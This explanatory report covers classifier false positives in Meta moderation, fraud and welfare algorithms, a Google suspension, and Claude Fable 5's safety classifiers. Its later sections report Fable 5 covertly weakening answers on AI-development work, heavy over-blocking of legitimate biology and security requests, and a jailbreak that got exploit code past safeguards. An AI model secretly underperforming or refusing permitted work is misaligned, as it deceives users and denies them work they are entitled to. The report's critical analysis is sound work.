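A classifier's mistake harms a user most when the platform removes the whole account. In March 2026, Camille Hanson learned that Meta had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion on the grounds that they broke its rules on fraud and deception. She and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review, according to *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a New York Times investigation. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Meta never told her which post was the problem.

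The same investigation covered Athenia Rodney, who runs a New York group that celebrates Juneteenth, the holiday marking the end of slavery in the United States. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts, so the monitor may have correctly flagged the activity but wrongly attributed it to her. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta employees, but she got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened.

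In September, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her 20-year-old Facebook profile and her Instagram accounts. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian news reports, Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal without telling her which rule she had broken. She could reach only chatbots, which couldn't help.

Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that in autumn 2026 Meta also restricted pages belonging to the No Kings protest coalition, a Florida Senate candidate and the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. Prominent users like these can get a journalist's attention, so their cases are more likely to come to light than those of ordinary users.

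It is unclear how much human review an appeal gets. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules. It also said that people would remain involved in high-risk decisions such as account appeals, the news site OnMSFT reported. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. In June, Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, raised "due process concerns" about account bans, according to Bell's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (2026). Board member Michael McConnell wrote that users often find the appeal mechanisms "opaque, impractical or unavailable", as quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

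Meta told the New York Times that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, so those cases can't show whether the new AI is better or worse. The company is adopting the new AI quickly. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models took over about half of the moderation requests that people used to handle in 2025, and that Meta plans to exceed 90% for some kinds of content. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained these models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If those reviewers misread a dialect, the models could learn the same mistake, as the classifiers trained on tweets did.

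### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves out

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the company's new AI moderation systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts they shouldn't. It also quotes Meta's statement that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff on average and found 10% more real violations.

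Both accounts could be true. Suppose human moderators make 1,000 mistakes in a test, 900 on posts in common languages and 100 on posts in a rare one. On the same posts, an AI system makes 700 mistakes in the common languages and 170 in the rare one. The total falls by 13%, but mistakes in the rare language rise by 70%. A similar shift could affect speakers of a dialect or people who use a reclaimed slur.

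Without the error rate itself, readers also can't use the figure to work out how many people Meta wrongly penalises. If each decision is 13% less likely to be wrong but the company makes 20% more decisions, the number of mistakes rises by about 4%. An average over all moderation decisions is a poor guide to how often account bans are wrong, because bans are probably a small share of those decisions.

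Meta has been able to produce more detailed figures. An older Guardian report, *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents*, describes an internal system in which experts re-examined moderation decisions and scored their accuracy separately for languages such as English, Spanish, Arabic and Thai. Meta considered this "unfeasible" for some Hebrew content because it had no translations. Publishing the scores would help users of the languages covered, but a single score for English would still average accuracy on African American English with accuracy on every other variety.

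## Fraud detection in payments, welfare and online accounts

A payment with a stolen card can look identical to a genuine one, so fraud monitors rely on context, such as whether a payment, benefit claim or login fits the person's past behaviour or the behaviour of people in general. Honest people whose lives are unusual, or have just changed, can fail both comparisons.

### Scoring a payment

Suppose a cardholder's payments average £40, with a standard deviation of £15. A payment of £115 is five standard deviations above the average and looks suspicious, but it would be ordinary for somebody whose payments average £90 with a standard deviation of £60. As with an AI agent's own baseline, comparing customers with their own history helps avoid false alarms about odd but steady habits, but does little for somebody who has just moved abroad. A new customer has no history, so the monitor can compare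 them only with the population.

A trained classifier can combine many such comparisons into one score. Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024) audited classifiers of this kind in *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*, using two sets of simulated card payments. Most of the researchers work for the fraud-detection company Featurespace. The classifiers' inputs included each payment's amount, time and merchant, and features describing the cardholder's behaviour.

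Fraud was rare in both datasets. In the larger one, it made up roughly 0.12% of payments, assuming that the researchers kept every fraud when they thinned out the genuine payments for training. At that rate, a million payments would include 1,200 frauds. A monitor that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of genuine payments would raise 960 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones.

### Equal protection or equal false alarms

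Kamalaruban and colleagues checked whether the classifiers treated men and women alike. Their measures covered both protection, such as the share of fraud caught, and quality of service, such as the false-positive rate and precision.

The researchers first applied one threshold to everybody, set to give five false alarms for each fraud caught. The classifiers caught similar shares of the fraud against men and women, but the measures of service differed by more than the 5% that the researchers counted as significant. When they instead gave each sex its own threshold, so that both had the same number of false alarms per fraud caught, the shares of fraud caught differed, especially when they allowed few false alarms. A bank that equalises either fraud detection or service between men and women may therefore make the other less equal.

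The gaps in service were easy to miss because false-positive rates are low. Rates of 0.4% and 0.6% differ by only 0.2 percentage points, but the second is 50% higher. Kamalaruban and colleagues found the gaps only after dividing each difference by the larger of the two rates.

Part of the conflict is arithmetical. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision gives

f = d × b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − p) ÷ p

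where f is the false-positive rate, d the detection rate, b the base rate and p the precision. If two groups have the same detection rate and precision but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. In the larger dataset, men's and women's fraud rates differed by about 10%, so a gap of about that size would remain even with equal detection and precision. In the smaller one, they differed by only about 2%, too little to explain the whole gap in service.

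Removing gender from the inputs did not help, probably because other features revealed it. Since the payments were simulated, the audit can't show how often real banks decline genuine payments. Error counts also don't measure how much harm each error does. Kamalaruban and colleagues point out that this depends on the purchase, because a declined payment for essential goods can matter far more than one for a luxury.

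### Living arrangements and foreign ties in Denmark

Welfare agencies often look for households that differ from the usual pattern, rather than for changes in a customer's usual spending. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examines the fraud-control algorithms of Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark. Among its concerns is that the algorithms may discriminate against people with unusual household, family or residency patterns, or with foreign ties.

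Such features can be relevant to fraud, because entitlement to a benefit may depend on whether a claimant lives with a partner or in the country. But a disabled person who lives apart from their spouse because of the disability can look like somebody who falsely claims to live alone, and migrants tend to have more ties abroad than other people. Because both groups are small, they would stand out as outliers even if they reported everything correctly.

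Amnesty International concluded that the agency risks discriminating against disabled people, people on low incomes, migrants, refugees and marginalised racial groups. It also suggested that the system amounts to social scoring of a kind that the EU's AI Act prohibits. According to Hoosen (2024), the agency responded that its practices have a legal basis and are not social scoring. The Danish authorities also disputed specific findings, according to an editor's note in *How We Did It*, an account of the investigation published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

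A risk of discrimination is a weaker finding than a measured difference in false alarms. Measuring that difference would require knowing how many harmless households are in each group and how many of them the models flagged. Outsiders have trouble getting such information. GIJN reports that NNIT, which develops some of the algorithms, cited confidentiality when Amnesty asked about its contracts.

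### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam was unusually open about Smart Check, the model it designed to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran tests for them on applicants' data. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results.

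Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use nationality or gender. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and sent applications that scored above 0.56 for further checks. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model, one employee confirmed that the application was worth investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. Although a flag did not decide the outcome, it could lead to an investigation in which officials could demand bank statements and visit people's homes. Under the existing system, more than half of such investigations found no wrongdoing.

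The table shows how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The model had a much higher false-positive rate for non-Dutch applicants, meaning that it wrongly flagged a much larger share of the honest ones. Its precision was slightly lower for Dutch applicants, so slightly more of their flags were wrong as a share of the total. The city chose to equalise the third measure so that each group would bear the same burden of mistaken investigations.

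These figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others in the data deserved investigation, far more than the 7% or so of the city's welfare population that caseworkers had flagged. If 7% of applications deserved investigation and the error rates stayed the same, around nine in ten flags would be wrong. A council representing benefit recipients made a similar objection in 2022, calling the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

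To reduce the bias against migrants, the city gave more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants who had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. Suppose the training data held 100 people from each group, of whom 45 Western and 60 non-Western applicants had deserved investigation. Counting each of those 45 as about 1.17 people and each of those 60 as 0.875 gives both groups a total of 52.5. Weighting the remaining cases so that each group still adds up to 100 then gives both groups the same rate of misconduct in the training data.

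On past applications this nearly removed the gap, but it did not last.

| Stage | Who was wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch nationals; women |
| First model | Non-Dutch nationals, by about 30%; people with a non-Western nationality, almost twice as often; men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Little difference by nationality; men still more often |
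| Reweighted model, live pilot in 2023 | Dutch nationals; women, by 22% |

The correction had side effects even before the pilot. The difference in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, as one would expect from the formula above when recorded base rates differ. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than others, and the correction widened that gap.

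Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations and that its flags were hardly more likely to be right than those under the old process. The threshold of 0.56 was probably one cause. The city had trained the model on data in which more than half the cases deserved investigation, so the model scored ordinary applicants too high and flagged too many of them. Raising the threshold could have fixed that.

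The reason the bias reversed is less clear. The weights offset a pattern in old investigations, and if that pattern was weaker among new applicants, they would have overcorrected. Some of the reversal may also be chance, because the pilot lasted only a few months. The pilot's errors affected the same groups as the caseworkers' earlier errors, so the staff who judged the flags might have influenced the result.

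The city gives a more favourable account on its openresearch.amsterdam project page. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because the city ran the tests for Lighthouse Reports and could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

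### Britain's model for benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a trained classifier to check requests for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is a benefit for people on low incomes, and advances are repayable loans to people awaiting their first payment. The model refers high-risk requests to staff, who approve or refuse them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model referred requests from different groups in the year to March 2025, and how often those referrals were correct, meaning that staff refused the advance.

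| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 or over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
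| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 66 or over 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were less than a quarter as likely to be correct. DWP advises caution because the older group made up only 0.1% of the data. People of that age can usually get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from an older benefit, so their claims are bound to look unusual. That explanation doesn't apply to people aged 55 to 65, but they were also referred more often than those aged 35 to 44, and their referrals were also less likely to be correct.

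DWP emphasises that referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be correct as referrals of UK nationals. An employee reading a referral can therefore trust it about equally for either group. But if the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often with the same precision, it also wrongly referred them at least 2.27 times as often. An honest non-UK national was therefore more than twice as likely to be referred as an honest UK national.

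DWP judged the result for couples "good" because both ratios were below 1, regardless of how far below. The model referred couples nearly as often as single claimants, although referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct.

Overall, the department found "minimal concerns" of unfair treatment and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It argues that staff make every decision and that a wrongly referred claimant typically waits one extra day. A median of one day still leaves room for much longer delays, which matter to somebody with no income. The benefits of the model also seem modest. It led to about 7,000 refusals in three years and directly saved less than £5 million, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

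In August 2026, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed an inquiry into the model. It reported in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that confidential data had satisfied it that nationality was not a risk factor. Treatment could still be unequal, because other inputs can act as proxies for nationality, as they did for gender in the payment audit. The IMA also concluded that EU citizens faced no greater risk of disadvantage, but readers can't check this against DWP's published figures, which combine all foreign nationals.

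The analysis leaves out race, disability and sex because too few of the referred claimants had answered DWP's equality questions. DWP requires answers from at least 70% of a group. Trendall reports that Amnesty told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is also testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had sent for investigation and how the outcomes differed between groups. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that no such model refers claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures by group. The advances model sends requests to staff for a decision, so the reply may be accurate but leave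 out the kind of referral that affects claimants.

### How investigations distort the next model

A fraud model learns from past cases, but an agency knows the truth only about people it has investigated. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 commit fraud. Investigators check a random half of the claimants in the first district and a random 5% in the second. They find 100 cases of fraud in the first and 10 in the second.

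If a developer treats everyone who wasn't investigated as honest, the training data will show fraud rates of 1% in the first district and 0.1% in the second. A model trained on these data will rate the first district as ten times as risky, although the true rates are equal. If the agency then divides the next year's 5,500 investigations in proportion to the recorded fraud, it will again check 5,000 people in the first district and 500 in the second. It will find about 100 frauds in the first and ten in the second, which will seem to confirm the model.

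Leaving people the agency never investigated out of the training data causes a different error. Investigators mostly choose suspicious cases, so a model trained only on investigated cases will overestimate how common misconduct is among people in general, as Smart Check's scores did.

In the example, the agency can correct its records by dividing the number of frauds found in each district by the chance that a claimant there was investigated:

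- first district: 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200
- second district: 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200

The correction works because investigators selected people at random, with known probabilities. If they had followed tips or a model's scores, some kinds of people might have had no chance of being selected, and weighting could not have accounted for fraud among them.

The agency could therefore set aside 2,000 of its 5,500 investigations for a random sample of 1,000 people from each district. It would expect to find about 20 frauds in each sample, an estimated rate of 2% with a margin of error of roughly 0.9 percentage points. The agency would also learn the monitor's false-positive rate in each district, because it would know which of the sampled people were honest and could count how many of them the monitor flags. Investigators would check about 1,960 honest people, so the checks should be as light as possible, but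 nobody would be checked because of where they live.

DWP already uses random samples to estimate most of its losses. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), benefits measured this way that year made up 91% of the department's spending on benefits and pensions. These estimates include mistakes that a search for dishonest claimants would probably miss. In 2025–26, officials' errors led to £1.2 billion of underpayments, and claimants missed out on another £3.7 billion because of their own errors, such as not reporting that a disability had become worse.

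The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has no formal programme of random checks for advances, according to a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), so its estimate of the fraud ranges from nothing to £60 million a year. It does send staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, mixed with high-risk ones. DWP's fairness assessment compares the results and finds the model 2.9 times as good as random selection at finding fraud. If half the sample were high-risk requests and the department used the raw average, the ratio could not exceed 2, so it presumably adjusted for the actual proportions of high-risk and low-risk requests. Without that adjustment, the sample would greatly exaggerate how common fraud is.

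Selecting cases at random does not remove bias from the investigation itself. If staff are quicker to see dishonesty in a foreign claimant's paperwork, they will record too much fraud among foreigners even in a random sample. DWP reduces one source of bias by not telling staff the model's risk rating or whether the model made the referral. Amsterdam admitted that its labels for past cases had been open to subjective interpretation, and changing the weights of those cases could not make the labels more accurate.

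### A Google account suspended by mistake

Technology companies use similar monitors to detect when somebody has taken over a customer's account. On 28 November 2026, a developer named Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he had been trying to use Antigravity, Google's coding application, which first prompted him to verify his identity. Noah wrote that Google banned his account, a secondary one, during the verification.

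Many developers concluded that they could lose their email and photos by using Google's AI products. Google replied that the suspension was "a mistake on our part" and unrelated to the account holder's use of AI. It blamed automated systems that look for hijacking or abuse, compared them to a bank's checks for fraudulent access, and acknowledged that they occasionally produce false positives. The company restored the account within a day.

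Neither Google's statement nor the developer's posts, as Sharma reports them, identify the behaviour that triggered the alarm. Starting a trial of a new product on a long-unused account may have triggered it, because a hijacker might do the same. But Sharma mentions neither a long period of inactivity nor a new trial, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

One suspension isn't enough to estimate Google's false-positive rate, but a second complaint shows that one flag can affect several services. Another developer, Ed Andersen, wrote that Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income and led to his removal from YouTube's programme for paying creators. He argued that Google should block only the service with the problem. Google says it already does this when somebody misuses its Gemini or Antigravity products, and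 it warns the user first. That policy doesn't cover a suspected hijacking, where leaving the other services open could help a thief.

As with Meta's account removals, publicity probably helped. Noah's post reached millions of people, and a Google DeepMind employee publicly promised a fix. Most users have only an appeal form. Google says it will let more suspended users prove who they are with a code sent by text message. The code gives Google evidence that an anomaly score doesn't provide, but it won't help users who have lost their phone number, and a thief who controls the number could also pass the test.

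## Claude Fable 5 and the blocking of legitimate specialists

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, with classifiers that blocked a great deal of harmless work. The classifiers are trained to detect certain subjects, not anomalies, so a bizarre question about poetry gets through while a routine one about viruses may not. The false alarms still fall mainly on small groups, because biologists and security engineers routinely work on the subjects the classifiers detect. Anthropic also made the classifiers over-block on purpose, so the case shows which professions and tasks that choice disrupts.

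### The June launch

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

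Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. It widened the block because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because Fable 5 could do practical scientific work. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and it beat specialised protein models without being trained for the task. Gene therapies use this kind of virus for delivery, but the same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 until it could build a narrower classifier.

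### Complaints from disease and security researchers

The best-known complaint came from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes his bug report to Anthropic. Famulare wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of "essentially every session", including one where the only input was "hello!". The model had not yet read any files or used any tools.

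The trigger was probably text that Claude Code sends with every request, rather than the greeting itself. Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a post by a company that sells code-review software, reports that Famulare concluded the classifier was scoring this text. It included the names of the data servers connected to the account, and one name mentioned the global burden of disease. This explanation fits Anthropic's description of the classifiers in its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. They check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A disease researcher's tools could therefore set off a false alarm in every session, whatever the researcher asks.

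Other users reported that Fable 5 would not help edit the résumé of an application security architect, or work on laboratory management software that had nothing to do with research. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, complained that the word "cancer" was enough to trigger the biology classifier. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief found that terms central to routine defensive work, such as "CVEs" (entries in a public list of known software flaws), often caused a fallback. These reports show what kinds of mistakes the classifiers made but not how often, since people whose requests went through had no reason to file a bug report.

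### The hidden restriction on AI development

Anthropic had promised to tell users about every fallback, but Famulare described the switch as silent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer.

Another restriction was designed to be invisible to users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker answers when it detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* notes that Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety.

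The company estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If 0.1% of organisations produced all of that traffic and used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, the restriction would affect 30% of their requests. AI developers probably use it more than average, so the real share would be lower, but the 0.03% figure is a poor guide to how much the restriction would affect them.

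Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called the hidden restriction "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible, with flagged requests falling back to Opus 4.8.

Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduces Anthropic's explanation. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard to find out what gets past it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests, which allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off, and a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

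Weakening answers secretly would also have made those false positives hard to count. A user who received a weakened answer by mistake would probably have blamed the model's ability instead of reporting an error. A visible fallback at least gives users a reason to complain and lets outside testers measure how often it occurs.

### Why "under 5% of sessions" hides the burden

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief called this a false-positive rate, but it is a fallback rate, which counts correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. It is also an average over all users, so it can be low even if most specialists' sessions fall back. For example, if biologists accounted for 4% of sessions and 90% of their sessions fell back, compared with 1% of everyone else's, the average would be about 4.6%.

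Outside testers found very different rates in June, depending on what they asked.

| Test | What it counts | Share that fell back or met a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own figure | Sessions of all kinds | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | Tasks | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Questions | Nearly 100% |

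The last four figures come from *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. They don't contradict Anthropic's figures, because a test made up of science questions is very different from an average session, and these rates are per question or task rather than per session.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Fable 5's score on the overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. A customer who looked only at the overall index would not have known that the model was close to unusable for some scientific work without a fallback. The fallback wasn't automatic for developers using Anthropic's API, who got a refusal unless they had turned it on.

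### Health questions and school biology

The classifiers affected patients as well as specialists. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 questions from a public collection of health searches into Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June. Fable 5 sent 243 of them (48.6%) to Opus 4.8 without starting an answer. It began answering another 21 but stopped partway through. This may be worse for a patient than a fallback, because an interrupted answer can lack the qualification that would have followed.

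| Subject | Questions | Sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 36 | 88.9% |
| Pregnancy and reproduction | 29 | 79.3% |
| Infectious disease | 50 | 68.0% |
| Mental and behavioural health | 19 | 26.3% |

The groups are too small for an exact ranking, but the difference between cancer and mental health is unlikely to be due to chance. Wording seemed to matter too. Fable 5 diverted 21 of the 22 questions containing "survive" and none of the 21 about treatment. It diverted "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" but answered "Does a lump mean cancer?" It also answered "Can high blood pressure cause blue lips?" but diverted the same question about low blood pressure. The questions in each pair also differ in medical content, so the study can't show whether the wording or the content made the difference.

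Adiniaev and colleagues did not separately check that every question was harmless, though it is hard to see the danger in most of the examples they give. They also didn't record whether Opus 4.8, the weaker model, answered the questions that Fable 5 diverted to it, so the nearly half that were diverted may still have been answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model they tested for comparison, answered about 90% of the diverted questions. It declined 19% of the whole set, mostly questions that Fable 5 had not diverted.

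A smaller anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about giraffes and natural selection. It also blocked 11 on virology, nine on college chemistry and eight on college medicine, but none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

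The biology result is at least partly intended behaviour, since Anthropic had decided to block most biology, although the test counts it as a failure to distinguish schoolwork from research. The computer security result differs from the near-total refusals in Vals AI's testing, which could be because exam questions about concepts may not resemble the practical tasks that the cybersecurity classifier was meant to detect.

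### The July classifier and the safety margin

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers' technique got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

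Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. It described the work the technique had unlocked as routine and defensive. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but didn't give a rate.

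Anthropic also said that it deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are harmless. Its classifiers are meant to stop clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which either a defender or an attacker might make. The classifiers also block a band of probably harmless requests close to the ambiguous ones, called the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

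Suppose 250 of every 10,000 coding requests fall within the margin, and one in 50 of those is harmful. Blocking all 250 would stop five harmful requests and 245 harmless ones.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only a little more than the classifier would normally allow. If the classifier's limit is far from anything dangerous, these jailbreaks yield only material from the margin or something slightly more ambiguous. Anthropic put the jailbreaks that people had reported by then in this minor category. To limit what jailbreaks can unlock, the margin also blocks harmless answers for people who never attempt one.

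### The August biology update

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. The classifier has a "constitution", a set of written rules defining what it should allow and what it should block. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and research that could be used for harm.

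Unlike moving a threshold, rewriting the rules can change how the classifier scores requests relative to each other. New training examples can teach it to score a question about a blood test lower than one about growing a virus. Anthropic says that its classifier now makes such distinctions better and also allows more of the requests that used to fall within the safety margin. It didn't publish miss rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better recognition and how much from accepting more risk.

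In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products combined. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that the over-blocking had become a running joke by the time of the update, and that users had complained of sessions stopping in the middle of a task. The update mainly helped students, healthcare workers and people with everyday health questions. Anthropic said that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still fall back, now to the newer Opus 5.

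An 85% cut in biology fallbacks can leave specialists no better off. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 fallbacks came from everyday questions and 100 from researchers. If the update removed 850 of the everyday ones and none of the researchers', the total would fall by 85%, and the researchers' share would rise from 10% to two-thirds. This fits Anthropic's later description of the update in *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, where the 85% refers to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

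The same announcement reported that the cybersecurity classifiers for the next version, Fable 5.1, produced 60% fewer false positives. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, the kind of work that had led to the July classifier. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Writing exploits, searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities and testing a network by attacking it still caused a fallback.

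The cybersecurity classifiers had also been interfering with work outside security. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points to a footnote in Anthropic's results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test with tasks in fields such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computational biology. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 60.9%. In the footnote, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened", although paddo found no cybersecurity tasks in the test. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

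### Mistakes and deliberate blocks

Fable 5's users met the same notice whether a classifier had misread them or had done what Anthropic intended. The causes need different remedies.

| Example | Why the request fell back | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| "hello!", or editing a résumé | The classifier misread harmless text or the material around it | A more accurate classifier |
| A school question about natural selection | Anthropic blocked most biology at launch, including probably harmless requests | A narrower safety margin |
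| A virologist's research question | The answer could help either a vaccine researcher or an attacker | Evidence about who is asking |

The virologist's request is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can serve good or harmful purposes. Developers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, so the text of a request may not reveal its purpose.

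Blocking an honest virologist is a false positive by the definition used so far, because the request is harmless. Anthropic counts a false positive only when the classifier fires on content outside its assigned scope, and it treats virology research as within that scope. Anthropic's false-positive rate for biology could fall to zero even if every virologist still got the weaker model. Anyone comparing developers' false-positive rates needs to know how each developer defines a false positive.

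This difference in definition also affects what users pay. According to its help page, Anthropic charges users who pay by usage for requests that its biology, distillation or AI-development classifiers block before any answer appears. The company says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September. It doesn't charge for requests that other classifiers, such as the one for cybersecurity, block at that stage. If a classifier blocks an answer partway through, the user pays for the input and the output produced up to that point.

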